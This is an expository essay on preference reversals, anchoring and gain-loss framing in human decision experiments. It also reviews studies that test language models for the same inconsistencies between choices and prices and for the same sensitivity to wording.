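Someone could choose the P-bet and price the $-bet higher without making any mistake. Suppose she prefers the P-bet to the $-bet, the $-bet to 5 dollars, and 5 dollars to the P-bet. She will then price the $-bet above 5 dollars and the P-bet below it. Her preferences are intransitive, since they run in a circle, but her prices reflect them accurately. Some theories of choice, such as regret theory, allow such preferences.

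In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated this possibility from a failure of procedure invariance by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum. These choices are useful when the sum lies between the two prices. If someone chooses the P-bet over the $-bet but prices the P-bet at 4 dollars and the $-bet at 6, their choices between each bet and 5 dollars show which explanation applies.

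| 5 dollars or the $-bet? | 5 dollars or the P-bet? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| $-bet | 5 dollars | Preferences run in a circle |
| 5 dollars | 5 dollars | Price of the $-bet is too high |
| $-bet | P-bet | Price of the P-bet is too low |
| 5 dollars | P-bet | Both prices are wrong |

As Loomes and Pogrebna summarize the results, the main cause was overpricing of the $-bet, meaning only that people priced it higher than their own choices implied. Underpricing of the P-bet contributed, and circular preferences accounted for perhaps 5 to 10% of the effect.

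Loomes and Pogrebna had two reservations about the 1990 study. Participants knew that the experimenters would use their prices only to rank the bets, so they had no incentive to get the amounts right. And a fixed sum can reveal a participant's circular preferences only if it falls in the right range for that participant.

Loomes and Pogrebna's own experiment dealt with both problems. The $-bet offered a 25% chance of £50 and the P-bet an 80% chance of £12. Each of 184 participants chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose between each bet and a range of sure amounts, making each of these choices four times. Loomes and Pogrebna used this second set of choices to estimate the sure amount at which each person would take the bet half the time. Participants also valued each bet directly four times, using a slider that always started at zero. The valuation task used the standard payment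 scheme and did not mention buying or selling.

| | Average value inferred from choices | Average value stated directly |
|---|---|---|
| P-bet | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| $-bet | £6.55 | £18.32 |

When values were inferred from choices, only 13 people showed a reversal, 12 in the usual direction and one in the other. When people stated their values directly, 117 showed the usual reversal and one showed the opposite. Circular preferences would also have affected the inferred values, so they can explain only a small part of the effect. People overpriced the P-bet by only 8%, but their average price for the $-bet was 2.8 times what their choices implied.

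Each procedure gave orderly results on its own. People who put a high price on one $-bet also tended to put a high price on another, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean that people ranked in exactly the same order on both bets), so the prices weren't random. But the correlation between the price people stated for a $-bet and the value inferred from their choices for the same bet was only 0.17.

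Choices can be less stable than prices, and Loomes and Pogrebna do not treat choices as the true preferences and prices as a distorted report of them. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* describes 22 studies in which the context of a decision affected prices less than choices. In one, people could have two macarons or wait a week longer for three. When the two were available immediately, 43% chose to wait for three, compared with 88% when both options were about a year away. When other participants said what they would pay, 76% put the higher price on the three macarons in the first case and 88% in the second.

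### Answers in money give more weight to money

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people set a bid by starting from the prize and adjusting downward for the bet's drawbacks. If they adjust too little, they overprice the bet with the larger prize. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. The student's bids fit this account quite well. He bid 400 points for the P-bet, the most he could win from it, so he made no adjustment for the small chance of losing.

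Slovic and his colleagues later proposed a more general principle, called scale compatibility. It holds that people give more weight to a feature of an option when it is in the same units as the answer they have to give. A price and a prize are both amounts of money, so people give the prize extra weight when they price a bet. When they choose between bets, they don't have to name an amount, and they may give more weight to the chance of winning. This explains why people overprice mainly the $-bet.

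One way to test scale compatibility is to ask for answers in units other than money. Collins and James gave participants a sum of money and asked what chance of winning a prize they would need to trade the money for the gamble. These answers conflicted with participants' choices less often than prices did, as scale compatibility predicts.

A rival explanation, that people are unsure what bets are worth, also predicts this. Loomes and Pogrebna credit MacCrimmon and Smith (1986) with the point that this uncertainty leaves more room to overprice a $-bet. No sensible person would ask more than £12 for a chance of £12, but someone could ask £15 or £20 for a chance of £50 without being obviously wrong. If people have to answer with a probability instead, the room for error changes, and the asymmetry could even reverse. Collins and James add that fewer reversals need not mean better reasoning, because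 in their data people who made more errors within a single task sometimes showed fewer conflicts between tasks.

Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) suggested that the type of response people give changes how they combine a bet's features, not how much weight they give each one. In some of their conditions, people seemed to add the subjective probability and the value of the prize when rating a bet's attractiveness, and to multiply them when pricing it. Suppose that in both tasks a person assigns a P-bet a probability of 0.8 and a prize value of 0.3, and a $-bet a probability of 0.4 and a prize value of 0.65. Adding gives 1.10 for the P-bet and 1.05 for the $-bet, so the person rates the P-bet as more attractive. Multiplying gives 0.24 and 0.26, so the person prices the $-bet higher.

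### Could noise produce the pattern?

All these accounts assume that there are real preference reversals to explain. The most serious recent challenge to that assumption is *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026). Most studies compare the percentage of people who choose the safer bet with the percentage who price it higher, and treat a difference as evidence against stable preferences. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that the two percentages can differ even if everyone has a stable preference, provided that people make errors and differ from one another.

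Suppose that 40 of 100 people strongly prefer the P-bet and the other 60 slightly prefer the $-bet. They all price the bets accurately, so 40 put the higher price on the P-bet. When choosing, the 40 with a strong preference always choose the bet they prefer, but the 60 with a slight preference pick the P-bet by mistake 40% of the time, so 24 of them choose it, for a total of 64. An experimenter would find 24 people who chose the P-bet but priced the $-bet higher, and nobody who did the opposite. This is the classic asymmetric pattern, even though nobody's preference changed between the two tasks.

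For one person, the theory is simple. Let *d* be how much more the person values the P-bet than the $-bet. Each answer depends on *d* plus an error, and choosing and pricing may have different errors. Then

$$P(\text{choose the P-bet}) = F_c(d), \qquad P(\text{price the P-bet higher}) = F_v(d)$$

where the two functions give the probability that the error in choosing, or in pricing, is too small to outweigh *d*. If errors are equally likely to favor either bet, both functions equal one half when *d* is zero. When *d* is positive, both probabilities are therefore at least one half, and when it is negative, both are at most one half. They need not be equal, because one procedure may be noisier than the other, but they must lie on the same side of one half.

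A group's choices and valuations can differ more, as the 64% and 40% in the example show. How much more depends on what one assumes about errors and preferences. O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which combinations are possible under several sets of assumptions. They then checked these against 323 earlier experiments, nearly all on preference reversals, and 424 newer ones from two studies that had collected choices and valuations for another purpose. The last two columns of the table give the share of experiments that break each rule by more than chance would explain.

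| Assumptions, in addition to stable preferences | What the two percentages must do | Earlier experiments | Newer experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and pricing have identical errors | Be equal | 67% | 55% |
| Errors are symmetric and unrelated to preferences, and preferences are symmetric around their average | Lie on the same side of 50% | 20% | 12% |
| Errors are symmetric and unrelated to preferences | Stay within a wider region | 9% | 0.5% |
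| Errors are symmetric | Differ by no more than 50 points | 3% | 0% |

The usual test, in the first row, assumes that choosing and pricing have identical errors, and it appears to refute stable preferences in most experiments. No one has a good reason to make that assumption. Without it, 80 to 90% of the experiments are consistent with stable preferences, even under the strictest of the other three rules.

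"Consistent" is a weak claim here. Under that rule, 45% of the earlier experiments did fall on opposite sides of 50%, but with about 100 people in a typical experiment, many were too close to 50% to count. The loosest rule would allow a group in which 70% choose the P-bet and only 25% price it higher. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that such tests have little power to detect instability. They show that comparing two percentages was never good evidence on this question, but they don't show that people have stable preferences.

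The newer experiments allowed a stronger test because they recorded both choices and valuations from the same people. O'Donoghue and colleagues sorted the experiments into 84 groups that each used one valuation task. Assuming that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, they estimated the average preference separately from choices and from valuations. The two averages differed significantly in 77% or 82% of the groups, depending on the method. But choices showed more caution than valuations in about half the groups and less in the other half.

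That result is a problem for the view that choosing always makes people more cautious than pricing, but less of a problem for the classic finding about P-bets and $-bets. The newer experiments used lists of choices in which one amount changed from row to row, and they varied what people were asked to value. When people compared a sure amount with an ordinary two-outcome gamble, the comparison most like pricing a bet, their choices did tend to be more cautious. Choices tended to be less cautious with three-outcome gambles, and comparisons between two gambles showed neither tendency. The assumption of normal distributions could also partly explain the rejections, since the valuations were noticeably skewed.

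Loomes and Pogrebna's data are harder to explain as noise because each person answered repeatedly. Of the 117 people who showed the usual reversal, 102 chose the P-bet all eight times. Of those 102, 85 put a typical value of more than £12 on the $-bet, although the P-bet could never pay more than £12. Each person valued each bet only four times, which is a small sample. But if pricing errors were as likely to be too low as too high, 85 out of 184 people would be very unlikely to make such large errors in the same direction.

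### The same bets put to language models

In May 2026, a researcher tested four language models (Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5) on 28 pairs of a P-bet and a $-bet, plus eight pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. For each pair, the researcher asked each model in three separate conversations which gamble it preferred, what the selling price of the first should be, and what the selling price of the second should be. Each question was run ten times for every combination of three prompt formats and the lowest and highest reasoning settings, for a total of 25,920 calls.

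Let *p* be the share of runs in which a model chooses the P-bet, and *q* the probability that a randomly drawn price for the P-bet is higher than a randomly drawn price for the $-bet, counting ties as half. The inconsistency rate is the probability that a random choice and a random pair of prices rank the bets differently:

$$I = p(1-q) + (1-p)q$$

The first term covers the classic reversal and the second covers the opposite one. Suppose a model chooses the P-bet in eight of ten runs, so *p* is 0.8. It prices the P-bet higher 30% of the time and prices the two bets equally 10% of the time, so *q* is 0.35. Then *I* is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.52 + 0.07 = 0.59.

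Some of this disagreement could arise just from pairing variable answers at random. But the two shares differ by 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45, so at least 45% of the pairs must disagree, however the answers are paired.

The table gives the averages over the four models in the main prompt format.

| | Lowest reasoning settings | Highest reasoning settings |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
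| Chose the P-bet, priced the $-bet higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the $-bet, priced the P-bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Minimum forced disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The models' inconsistency rate of 48.4% is hard to interpret by itself, because a model that answered every question by tossing a coin would have a rate of 50%. But that model would show both kinds of reversal equally often, and its forced disagreement would be zero. The models tested showed the classic reversal four times as often as the opposite one, much as people do. They were also rarely inconsistent when one gamble in a pair was plainly better, so they were able to compare gambles.

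All four models were more consistent at the highest reasoning settings, with Claude improving the most and GPT-5.5 the least. But the improvement came more from reducing random variation than from bringing choices and prices closer together. The forced disagreement fell by only 7 points, while the rest, which depends on how much the answers vary, fell from about 14 points to under 4. At the highest settings, nearly nine-tenths of the remaining disagreement was forced.

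The cause is unclear. Asking for a price may make a model give more weight to the prize, which is the scale compatibility explanation for the effect in people. The models may also have learned the pattern from the many texts that describe the effect, or from ordinary writing in which people talk about prices and choices differently.

### Testing one model instead of a crowd

Neither the inconsistency rate nor the forced disagreement can show by itself that a model lacks a stable preference. Suppose a model always chooses the P-bet but gives it the higher price only 55% of the time. Its forced disagreement is 0.45, as in the worked example. Yet the model could have a stable preference for the P-bet, with prices that are much noisier than its choices.

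The rule for one person separates the two cases. O'Donoghue and colleagues do not discuss language models, so applying their rule to them extends their argument. In the case just described, the shares are 1 and 0.55, both above one half. In the worked example, they are 0.8 and 0.35, on opposite sides of one half. If 0.8 and 0.35 were the model's true probabilities, no stable ranking of the two bets could produce them through errors that favor neither bet.

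Applying the rule to one model requires fewer assumptions than applying it to a group of people. An experimenter can run the same model hundreds of times, each time with an empty context window, so there is no need to account for differences between people or to assume anything about how preferences vary in a population. The inference still depends on three assumptions.

The errors must not be lopsided. Suppose a model values the P-bet at 4 dollars and always prices it correctly. It values the $-bet at 3.80, but prices it at 4.20 in 60% of runs and at 3.20 in the other 40%. These prices average 3.80, but the $-bet still gets the higher price in most runs, so the model would fail the test despite having a stable preference for the P-bet. Lopsided errors are quite plausible because, as MacCrimmon and Smith argued, there is more room to overprice a $-bet. But a procedure whose errors usually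 raise the price of one kind of bet is hard to tell apart from one that overprices it, which is what the psychologists said was happening.

The model must also have the same underlying preference in every run. Language models learn from text by millions of people, and a model might answer like a cautious writer in one run and like a bold one in the next. It would then count as a crowd, and the loosest rule for crowds would let the two shares differ by up to 0.5. The worked example would pass, since its shares differ by 0.45. If such a model lacked a single preference between the bets, it would be because it has several, not because choosing and pricing conflict.

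The observed shares must also be close to the true probabilities, and ten runs are too few to ensure this. A model that chose each bet half the time would still pick the P-bet at least eight times in about 5% of sets of ten runs. A pricing share of 0.35 could arise by chance even more easily if the true probability were one half. With 100 independent answers to each question, shares this far from one half would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

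We can't tell from the published averages how many pairs fail the test, because the rule applies to each model and each pair of bets separately. Forced disagreement above 0.5 on a single pair would guarantee a failure, but the averages of 0.34 and 0.27 could come from a few pairs that fail badly or from many that pass.

Researchers could learn more by copying Loomes and Pogrebna's design, having the model choose repeatedly between each bet and a range of sure amounts, and inferring from those choices how much it values the bet. If the reversals mostly disappeared, as they did for people, the model's choices would fit a single ranking and the conflict would come from how it names prices. Asking the model for a probability instead of a price would then test whether scale compatibility is the cause.

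## Valuations anchored on irrelevant numbers

A model's choices could all fit a single ranking even if that ranking did not exist before the first question. The same is true of people. Someone can settle on a first price almost at random, set later prices to match it, and appear to have known all along what everything was worth.

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) gave this pattern its name. An irrelevant number, which psychologists call an anchor, sets the overall level of a person's valuations, yet the valuations are sensibly ordered relative to one another. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) demonstrated anchoring by spinning a wheel of fortune and asking people whether the number of African nations in the United Nations was above or below the result. People who saw higher results then gave higher estimates of their own.

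### Social security numbers and bottles of wine

In the first experiment by Ariely and colleagues, 55 business students looked at six products with an average retail price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price (25 became $25) and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for each. Any of these answers could lead to a real purchase under a random-price scheme that rewards honest answers.

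| Product | Average price, lowest fifth of numbers | Average price, highest fifth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 3.0 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 3.5 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 3.2 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 3.2 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 2.3 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 2.2 |

The students with high numbers offered between 2 and 3.5 times as much as those with low numbers, but the two groups agreed about relative value. Students in the lowest fifth offered 1.36 times as much for the rare wine as for the average wine, and those in the highest fifth offered 1.35 times as much. More than 95% of the students offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball.

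Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices for a product rather than a single price. Suppose a student finds anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for the average wine, and anything from $10 to $50 for the rare one. At $25, she could say yes or no to either wine. If she happens to say yes to the average wine, that arbitrary first answer constrains her later ones. She has committed herself to valuing the average wine at $25 or more, so she must value the rare wine even more highly.

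### Paying people to listen to a noise

Someone who doesn't know what a trackball is good for has a reason to be unsure of its price. The next experiments therefore used a high-pitched noise, like a broadcast warning signal. Participants heard it for 30 seconds before they priced it, so they knew how unpleasant it was, and they had no market price to go by.

Some of the 132 participants first said whether they would hypothetically listen to the noise again for 10 cents, others did the same for 50 cents, and the rest considered no number. All then stated the smallest payment they would accept to hear it for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times for each duration. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for the 10-cent group and 44 cents for the group with no number. Participants sensibly asked for more to hear longer sounds, with averages of 28, 49 and 66 cents.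 The ratios between durations were about the same in all three groups, and the gap between the groups did not close over the nine rounds.

Another experiment made the sounds ten times as long and again used social security numbers. Half of the 90 students priced the sounds from shortest to longest, and the other half from longest to shortest. The first group started at $3.78 for 100 seconds, not far from the second group's $5.16 for 600 seconds. Each group then adjusted in the right direction, with the first ending at $7.15 for 600 seconds and the second at only $2.01 for 100 seconds. Students therefore asked $5.16 for the longest sound when it came first and $7.15 when it came last.

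Hearing more numbers did not undo the effect of the first. In another experiment, 44 students heard three different sounds and considered 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order. By the third sound everyone had considered the same three numbers, yet those who had started with 90 cents wanted 63 cents to listen to it, and those who had started with 10 wanted 45. Bidding in groups did not remove the effect either. Bids converged over time within each group, but not across groups. The average price for listening to a minute of noise was 67 cents in groups that began with 10 cents and $2.11 in groups that began with a dollar.

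### Same ratios, different levels

Imagine that Ruth and Omar, who are invented, take part in one of these experiments.

| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| First number considered | 10 cents | 90 cents |
| Price for 10 seconds | 20 cents | 60 cents |
| Price for 30 seconds | 35 cents | 105 cents |
| Price for 60 seconds | 50 cents | 150 cents |
| Price for 60 seconds divided by price for 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

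Ruth and Omar both ask for more money when the sound is longer, and neither has circular preferences. They would also pass the check Ariely and colleagues used, in which a computer tested every price by asking whether the participant would accept 5 cents less, and then 5 cents more.

We can write each person's price for a sound of duration *d* as

$$v(d) = k \cdot r(d)$$

where *r* gives the relative values, which Ruth and Omar share, and *k* is the level, which is three times as high for Omar. Dividing one of Omar's prices by another cancels *k*, and comparing them to see which is larger doesn't depend on it either. No test that only compares his prices for this noise with one another can reveal whether *k* came from a settled view of what his discomfort is worth or from the first number he considered. Ariely and colleagues add that someone who remembered every earlier choice and took care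 not to contradict it would never violate transitivity, even if the first choice had been arbitrary.

A test could reveal the level by comparing the noise with something else. Suppose Ruth and Omar are both indifferent between a minute of the noise and a minute with a finger in a vise, and both want a dollar for the vise. Then Ruth's 50 cents for the noise is too low and Omar's $1.50 is too high. Ariely and colleagues offered such a choice, between 30 seconds of noise and 30 seconds in a vise tightened slightly past the point of pain. The noise was chosen by 72% of those who had started with 10 cents and 64% of those who had started with 90 cents, which is not a significant difference. In the experiment with the longer sounds, people also ranked the noise against ten everyday annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off. Their anchors did not detectably affect the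 ranking.

These were small side experiments, but they suggest that the anchor raised the price people demanded without making them dislike the noise more. If so, people may have had a stable attitude to the noise and been unsure only how to turn it into money. This fits the finding that people's prices for gambles conflict with their choices. But uncertainty about money can't explain all of the anchoring, because it also appeared in the last experiment, where people traded sips of a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink against seconds of noise. Asking first about three minutes of noise instead of one roughly doubled the noise they would put up with to avoid the drink, from 82 to 162 seconds.

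### How much of the effect survives

Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects. The table compares the average prices given by people with high and low anchors as a ratio, where 1 means no difference. The figures for ordinary goods and lotteries come from a small meta-analysis in Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, which includes an experiment by Bergman and colleagues (2010) modelled on the one with social security numbers. The other two replications are Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, and Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*.

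| Experiment | What people priced | Source of the number | People | High-anchor price divided by low-anchor price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | Six products | Social security number | 55 | 1.71 |
| Bergman and colleagues | Six products | Social security number | 116 | 1.43 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, selling | Six products | Computer | 79 in each of two experiments | 1.00 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, buying | Six products | Computer | 78 | 0.99 |
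| Fudenberg and colleagues, selling | Six lotteries | Computer | 108 | 0.96 |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | Bottle of wine | Dice | 316 | 1.05 |
| Ariely and colleagues | Unpleasant noise | Experimenter's question | 132 | 1.50 |
| Maniadis and colleagues | Unpleasant noise | Experimenter's question | 116 | 1.29 |

For ordinary products, the difference fell from 71% to 43% when Bergman and colleagues used social security numbers again, and it almost disappeared when the number was visibly random. Fudenberg and colleagues found no effect for lotteries, but they still think there is a small one for ordinary goods. In their first experiment, the fifth of people with the highest numbers asked more for all six products than the fifth with the lowest, although the difference was significant only for a calculator.

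In the largest and clearest of these experiments, participants in Amsterdam rolled a ten-sided die twice to get a price between 0 and 9.90 euros, and said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it. Each extra euro in the rolled price raised their own selling price by about 2 cents, and the data rule out an effect much larger than 14 cents. In the original experiment, each extra dollar raised the price of the average wine by roughly 24 cents, assuming the digits were evenly spread.

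Ioannidis and colleagues conclude that anchors affect valuations when people take them to be informative. In an earlier study, about a third of participants said they thought their social security number was informative about the price. An experimenter who asks "Would you pay $95?" may likewise seem to be hinting that the product is worth about that much. On this view, people with high numbers are making a mistaken inference, much as a listener might read too much into a speaker's choice between "half-full" and "half-empty". The view fits the results for ordinary goods well, but it fits less well with the results for the three sounds, where everyone had considered the same three numbers and the first still mattered most. The order should have made no difference if people had treated the numbers as evidence, though that experiment had only 44 students.

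The evidence on the noise is less clear. Maniadis and colleagues repeated the 10- and 50-cent experiment as closely as they could at the University of Bologna. The higher number raised prices by 29%, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.25), compared with 50% in the original. Both figures come from averages that capped very high prices at about a dollar. When Maniadis and colleagues removed the cap, the difference in their data disappeared.

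Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the Bologna experiment was not a failure to replicate, because its data were also compatible with an effect larger than the original one. Nearly half of the Bologna prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to reduce them. They also report that in Simonsohn's class that year, the prices students gave for a comedy show ticket still correlated with their social security numbers, though the students were not actually buying tickets. I think they are right that the Bologna experiment settles little by itself.

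The data from the original noise experiment are lost, so nobody can compare the two data sets in detail. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* reports that a journal retracted a 2002 procrastination study Ariely co-wrote, after other researchers found signs of data tampering. That evidence does not concern the anchoring experiments, but it is another reason to rely on replications by other teams.

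Anchoring is much more reliable for factual estimates than for valuations. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka 2019) contrasts the strong effects that a large replication project found for factual questions with the inconsistent results for valuations. So a number that people know to be random probably has little or no effect on what they will pay for familiar goods. The case of Ruth and Omar requires only that a level could have come from something other than a prior valuation, such as a random number or a hint from the experimenter, so it doesn't depend on how common such effects are.

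### Coherent utilities in language models

People's answers may become coherent because they remember their first answer and stick to it. A language model that gets each question in a new conversation can't do that. If its answers are still coherent, the coherence must come from its training or from text that all the conversations share.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found this kind of coherence in models. They had models choose between many pairs of outcomes described in words, and found that a single set of utilities, one per outcome, predicted the choices well, especially for larger models. But these utilities have no natural zero, so adding 10 to all of them would leave every predicted choice the same. The method can reveal the order of the outcomes and the relative distances between them. It can reveal a level like Omar's only if the options include amounts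 of money, and it can rule out that the context set the ordering only if the ordering stays the same when the context changes.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, did vary the context, and measured values in money. Three models acted as travel assistants and chose between two hotel rooms in each of 240 prompts. The rooms differed in price and in six features, such as a harbor view or access to the hotel's club. Reusens and colleagues then fitted a formula in which a room's utility is

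$$U = \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_6 x_6 - \lambda \cdot \text{price}$$

where each *x* is a feature, each *β* is the weight the model gives it, and *λ* is the weight of a dollar. The extra amount that the model would pay for a feature is its *β* divided by *λ*.

When the prompt said nothing about the traveler, the formula fitted the choices of all three models fairly well, and those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro very well. Higher prices made the models less likely to choose a room, and attractive features made them more likely to. Gemini would pay 849 Hong Kong dollars a night for club access, OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,349 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B 1,874, compared with 437 for human guests in an earlier study.

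The researchers then added three past bookings in which the traveler always took the more expensive room. The price for club access rose by a factor of 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini. Unlike digits of a social security number, these bookings are good evidence of how freely the traveler spends, so a helpful assistant should give price less weight. If *λ* falls to a third of its old value and nothing else changes, every feature becomes worth three times as much and the ratios between their values stay the same, which is the difference between Ruth and Omar.

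Llama's ratios changed. Its price for a harbor view rose by a factor of 26, and its price for a smartphone in the room by only 2.5. The bookings also changed which of the two had the higher price. Without them, the view was priced at 511 dollars and the phone at 1,287, but with them the view was priced higher. This may also have been reasonable, if the rooms in the past bookings happened to have good views. Llama's estimates were the least stable of the three to begin with.

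Some changes to the prompt gave the models less reason to change their prices. When the description of the harbor view mentioned sunsets and the beautiful boats of very famous people, Gemini's price for the view almost doubled, and the other two models' prices more than quadrupled. But these details are still information about the view, so this isn't a clean test of the effect of an irrelevant number.

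For a clean test, an experimenter could tell the model that a number was randomly generated, ask whether it would accept that many cents for some chore, and then ask it to name its own price. The chore should be unfamiliar, since anchors have shifted one model's estimates of invented quantities but not its answers about facts it knew. The experimenter could start a new conversation, with a new random number, for every price. If the model had a settled valuation, its prices would still rise sensibly with the length of the chore. If each price depended on the latest number, as Ruth's and Omar's prices depended on their first, the model might ask for 60 cents for ten seconds after a high number and 50 cents for a minute after a low one.

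## Gain and loss wording in language models

Binz and Schulz (2023) found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, changed its answers to classic decision problems when the wording switched between gains and losses. Later experiments have covered many more models and runs. In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand measured six gaps between answers to gain and loss wording. GPT-4.1's gap was 62 points, and two of the others were larger.

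### Six models, with and without more to read

The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, all released in 2024 or 2025. When answering directly, they made 11,519 choices in the storm problem and three similar problems about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund and a wildfire.

In the original problems, the outbreak and the fund had only gain wording, and the storm and the wildfire had only loss wording. A model that was more cautious with lives than with equipment would have seemed to respond to the wording. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore added a mirrored version of each problem, which gave the same facts in the opposite wording. For example, "200 people are saved for certain" became "400 people will die for certain". Every topic then counted equally towards each wording.

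When given no other text, all six models chose the sure option less often under loss wording than under gain wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. They chose it in 83% to 100% of runs under gain wording, so they differed mainly in how they responded to loss wording. Llama 4 Maverick chose it in only 5% of loss runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in 70%, so its usual choice did not change. When the researchers paraphrased the original problems without switching between gains and losses, the gap between gain and loss wording varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

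In other runs, the models could first open some of seven information cards on matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. The limit was two, three or four cards. The table gives the framing gap in percentage points.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
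| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

With thousands of runs, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant, so the researchers decided before most of the runs to count gaps under 10 points as small. A gap passed as small only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay between −10 and +10. Of the 18 results with cards, only two passed (GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two), ten showed a clear gap of at least 10 points, and six were inconclusive. The threshold is a matter of judgment. No result would have passed with a limit of 5 points, and six would have passed with a limit of 15.

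The smaller gaps do not show that information makes models less sensitive to wording. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, so they mostly gave a model that leaned towards gambling under loss wording reasons to switch. The cards also described outcomes both as kept and as lost, which may have reduced the framing effect, as complete descriptions did in people. For GPT-4.1, nearly all of the remaining gap came from the outbreak described in deaths. With that topic excluded, its gap was at most one point whenever it had cards. The model may have recognized the famous disease problem or responded to the mention of people dying.

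Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original problems to 198 students. When students had opened at most one card, they chose the sure option in 69% of decisions under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. When they had opened more, the two rates did not clearly differ. This looks like the pattern in several models, but the comparison is weak. The students never saw the mirrored versions, and the two gain problems always came first, so topic, order and wording all changed together. Students also chose how many cards to open, and they opened fewer in the later problems, perhaps because they were tired.

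### The same odds in a request for advice

People usually ask a chatbot what they should do, not which of two programs it would choose. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* tested such requests for advice. In one, someone is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain wording mentions a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss wording mentions a 40% chance of not getting one. The researchers prepared 240 scenarios about health, finance, education or careers, and legal disputes, each with four different probabilities. Seven models had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

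The recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4% of 6,644 matched sets. In 92% of the sets that differed, the advice was one step more discouraging under loss wording, changing from "uncertain" to "no" (1,301 sets) or from "yes" to "uncertain" (681 sets). It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 sets.

Loss wording has the opposite effect in the disease problem, where it makes the gamble more attractive. The alternative to that gamble is a certain loss, whereas the startup request describes only the risky plan. The advice experiment is therefore closer to the ground beef example, in which the meat sounds worse when the label gives the percentage of fat.

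As with the beef, the wording might be a clue, in this case that the writer is worried about the plan. The researchers did not test this directly, but in one experiment they told GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the outcome was phrased positively or negatively. This reduced the share of changed recommendations only from 34.2% to 22.8%. If the models had been treating the wording as a clue they could set aside, the instruction should have worked better.

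Another remedy worked much better. The researchers replaced both wordings with one standard sentence that gave the probability of a positive outcome and then of no positive outcome. The share of changed recommendations fell to 6.7%, about the same as the 7.1% found when a model answered a single wording repeatedly. This was to be expected, because the gain and loss requests were now identical. The method is practical, since a program can rewrite a request before passing it to the model. But it doesn't show that the model can recognize two different wordings as equivalent. When DeKay gave people both halves of the information, worded differently in the gain and loss versions, a gap of 10 points remained. A similar test for models would give both probabilities but vary the wording.

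### What the comparison with reasoning models tested

Two of the models in the advice experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are reasoning models. Wording changed each one's recommendation in about 33% of sets, compared with 29% for GPT-4.1-mini, which answers directly, and 63% for GPT-4o-mini. These results seem to conflict with *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), a comparison of 20 models in which only the conversational ones seemed sensitive to gain-loss wording.

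But the gain and loss versions in that experiment described different outcomes. Ge and colleagues gave the models and 360 people three pairs of gambles. The loss versions put the word "lose" in front of the amounts, so an 80% chance of winning 5,000 became an 80% chance of losing 5,000.

| Option A | Option B | Average of A | Average of B | Better if amounts are gains | Better if amounts are losses |
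|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 | 32.64 | A | B |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 | A | B |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 | B | A |

Winning 5,000 and losing 5,000 are different outcomes, so description invariance does not require the same choice in both versions. If people's attitude to risk changes when real losses replace real gains, that is a reflection effect, not a framing effect.

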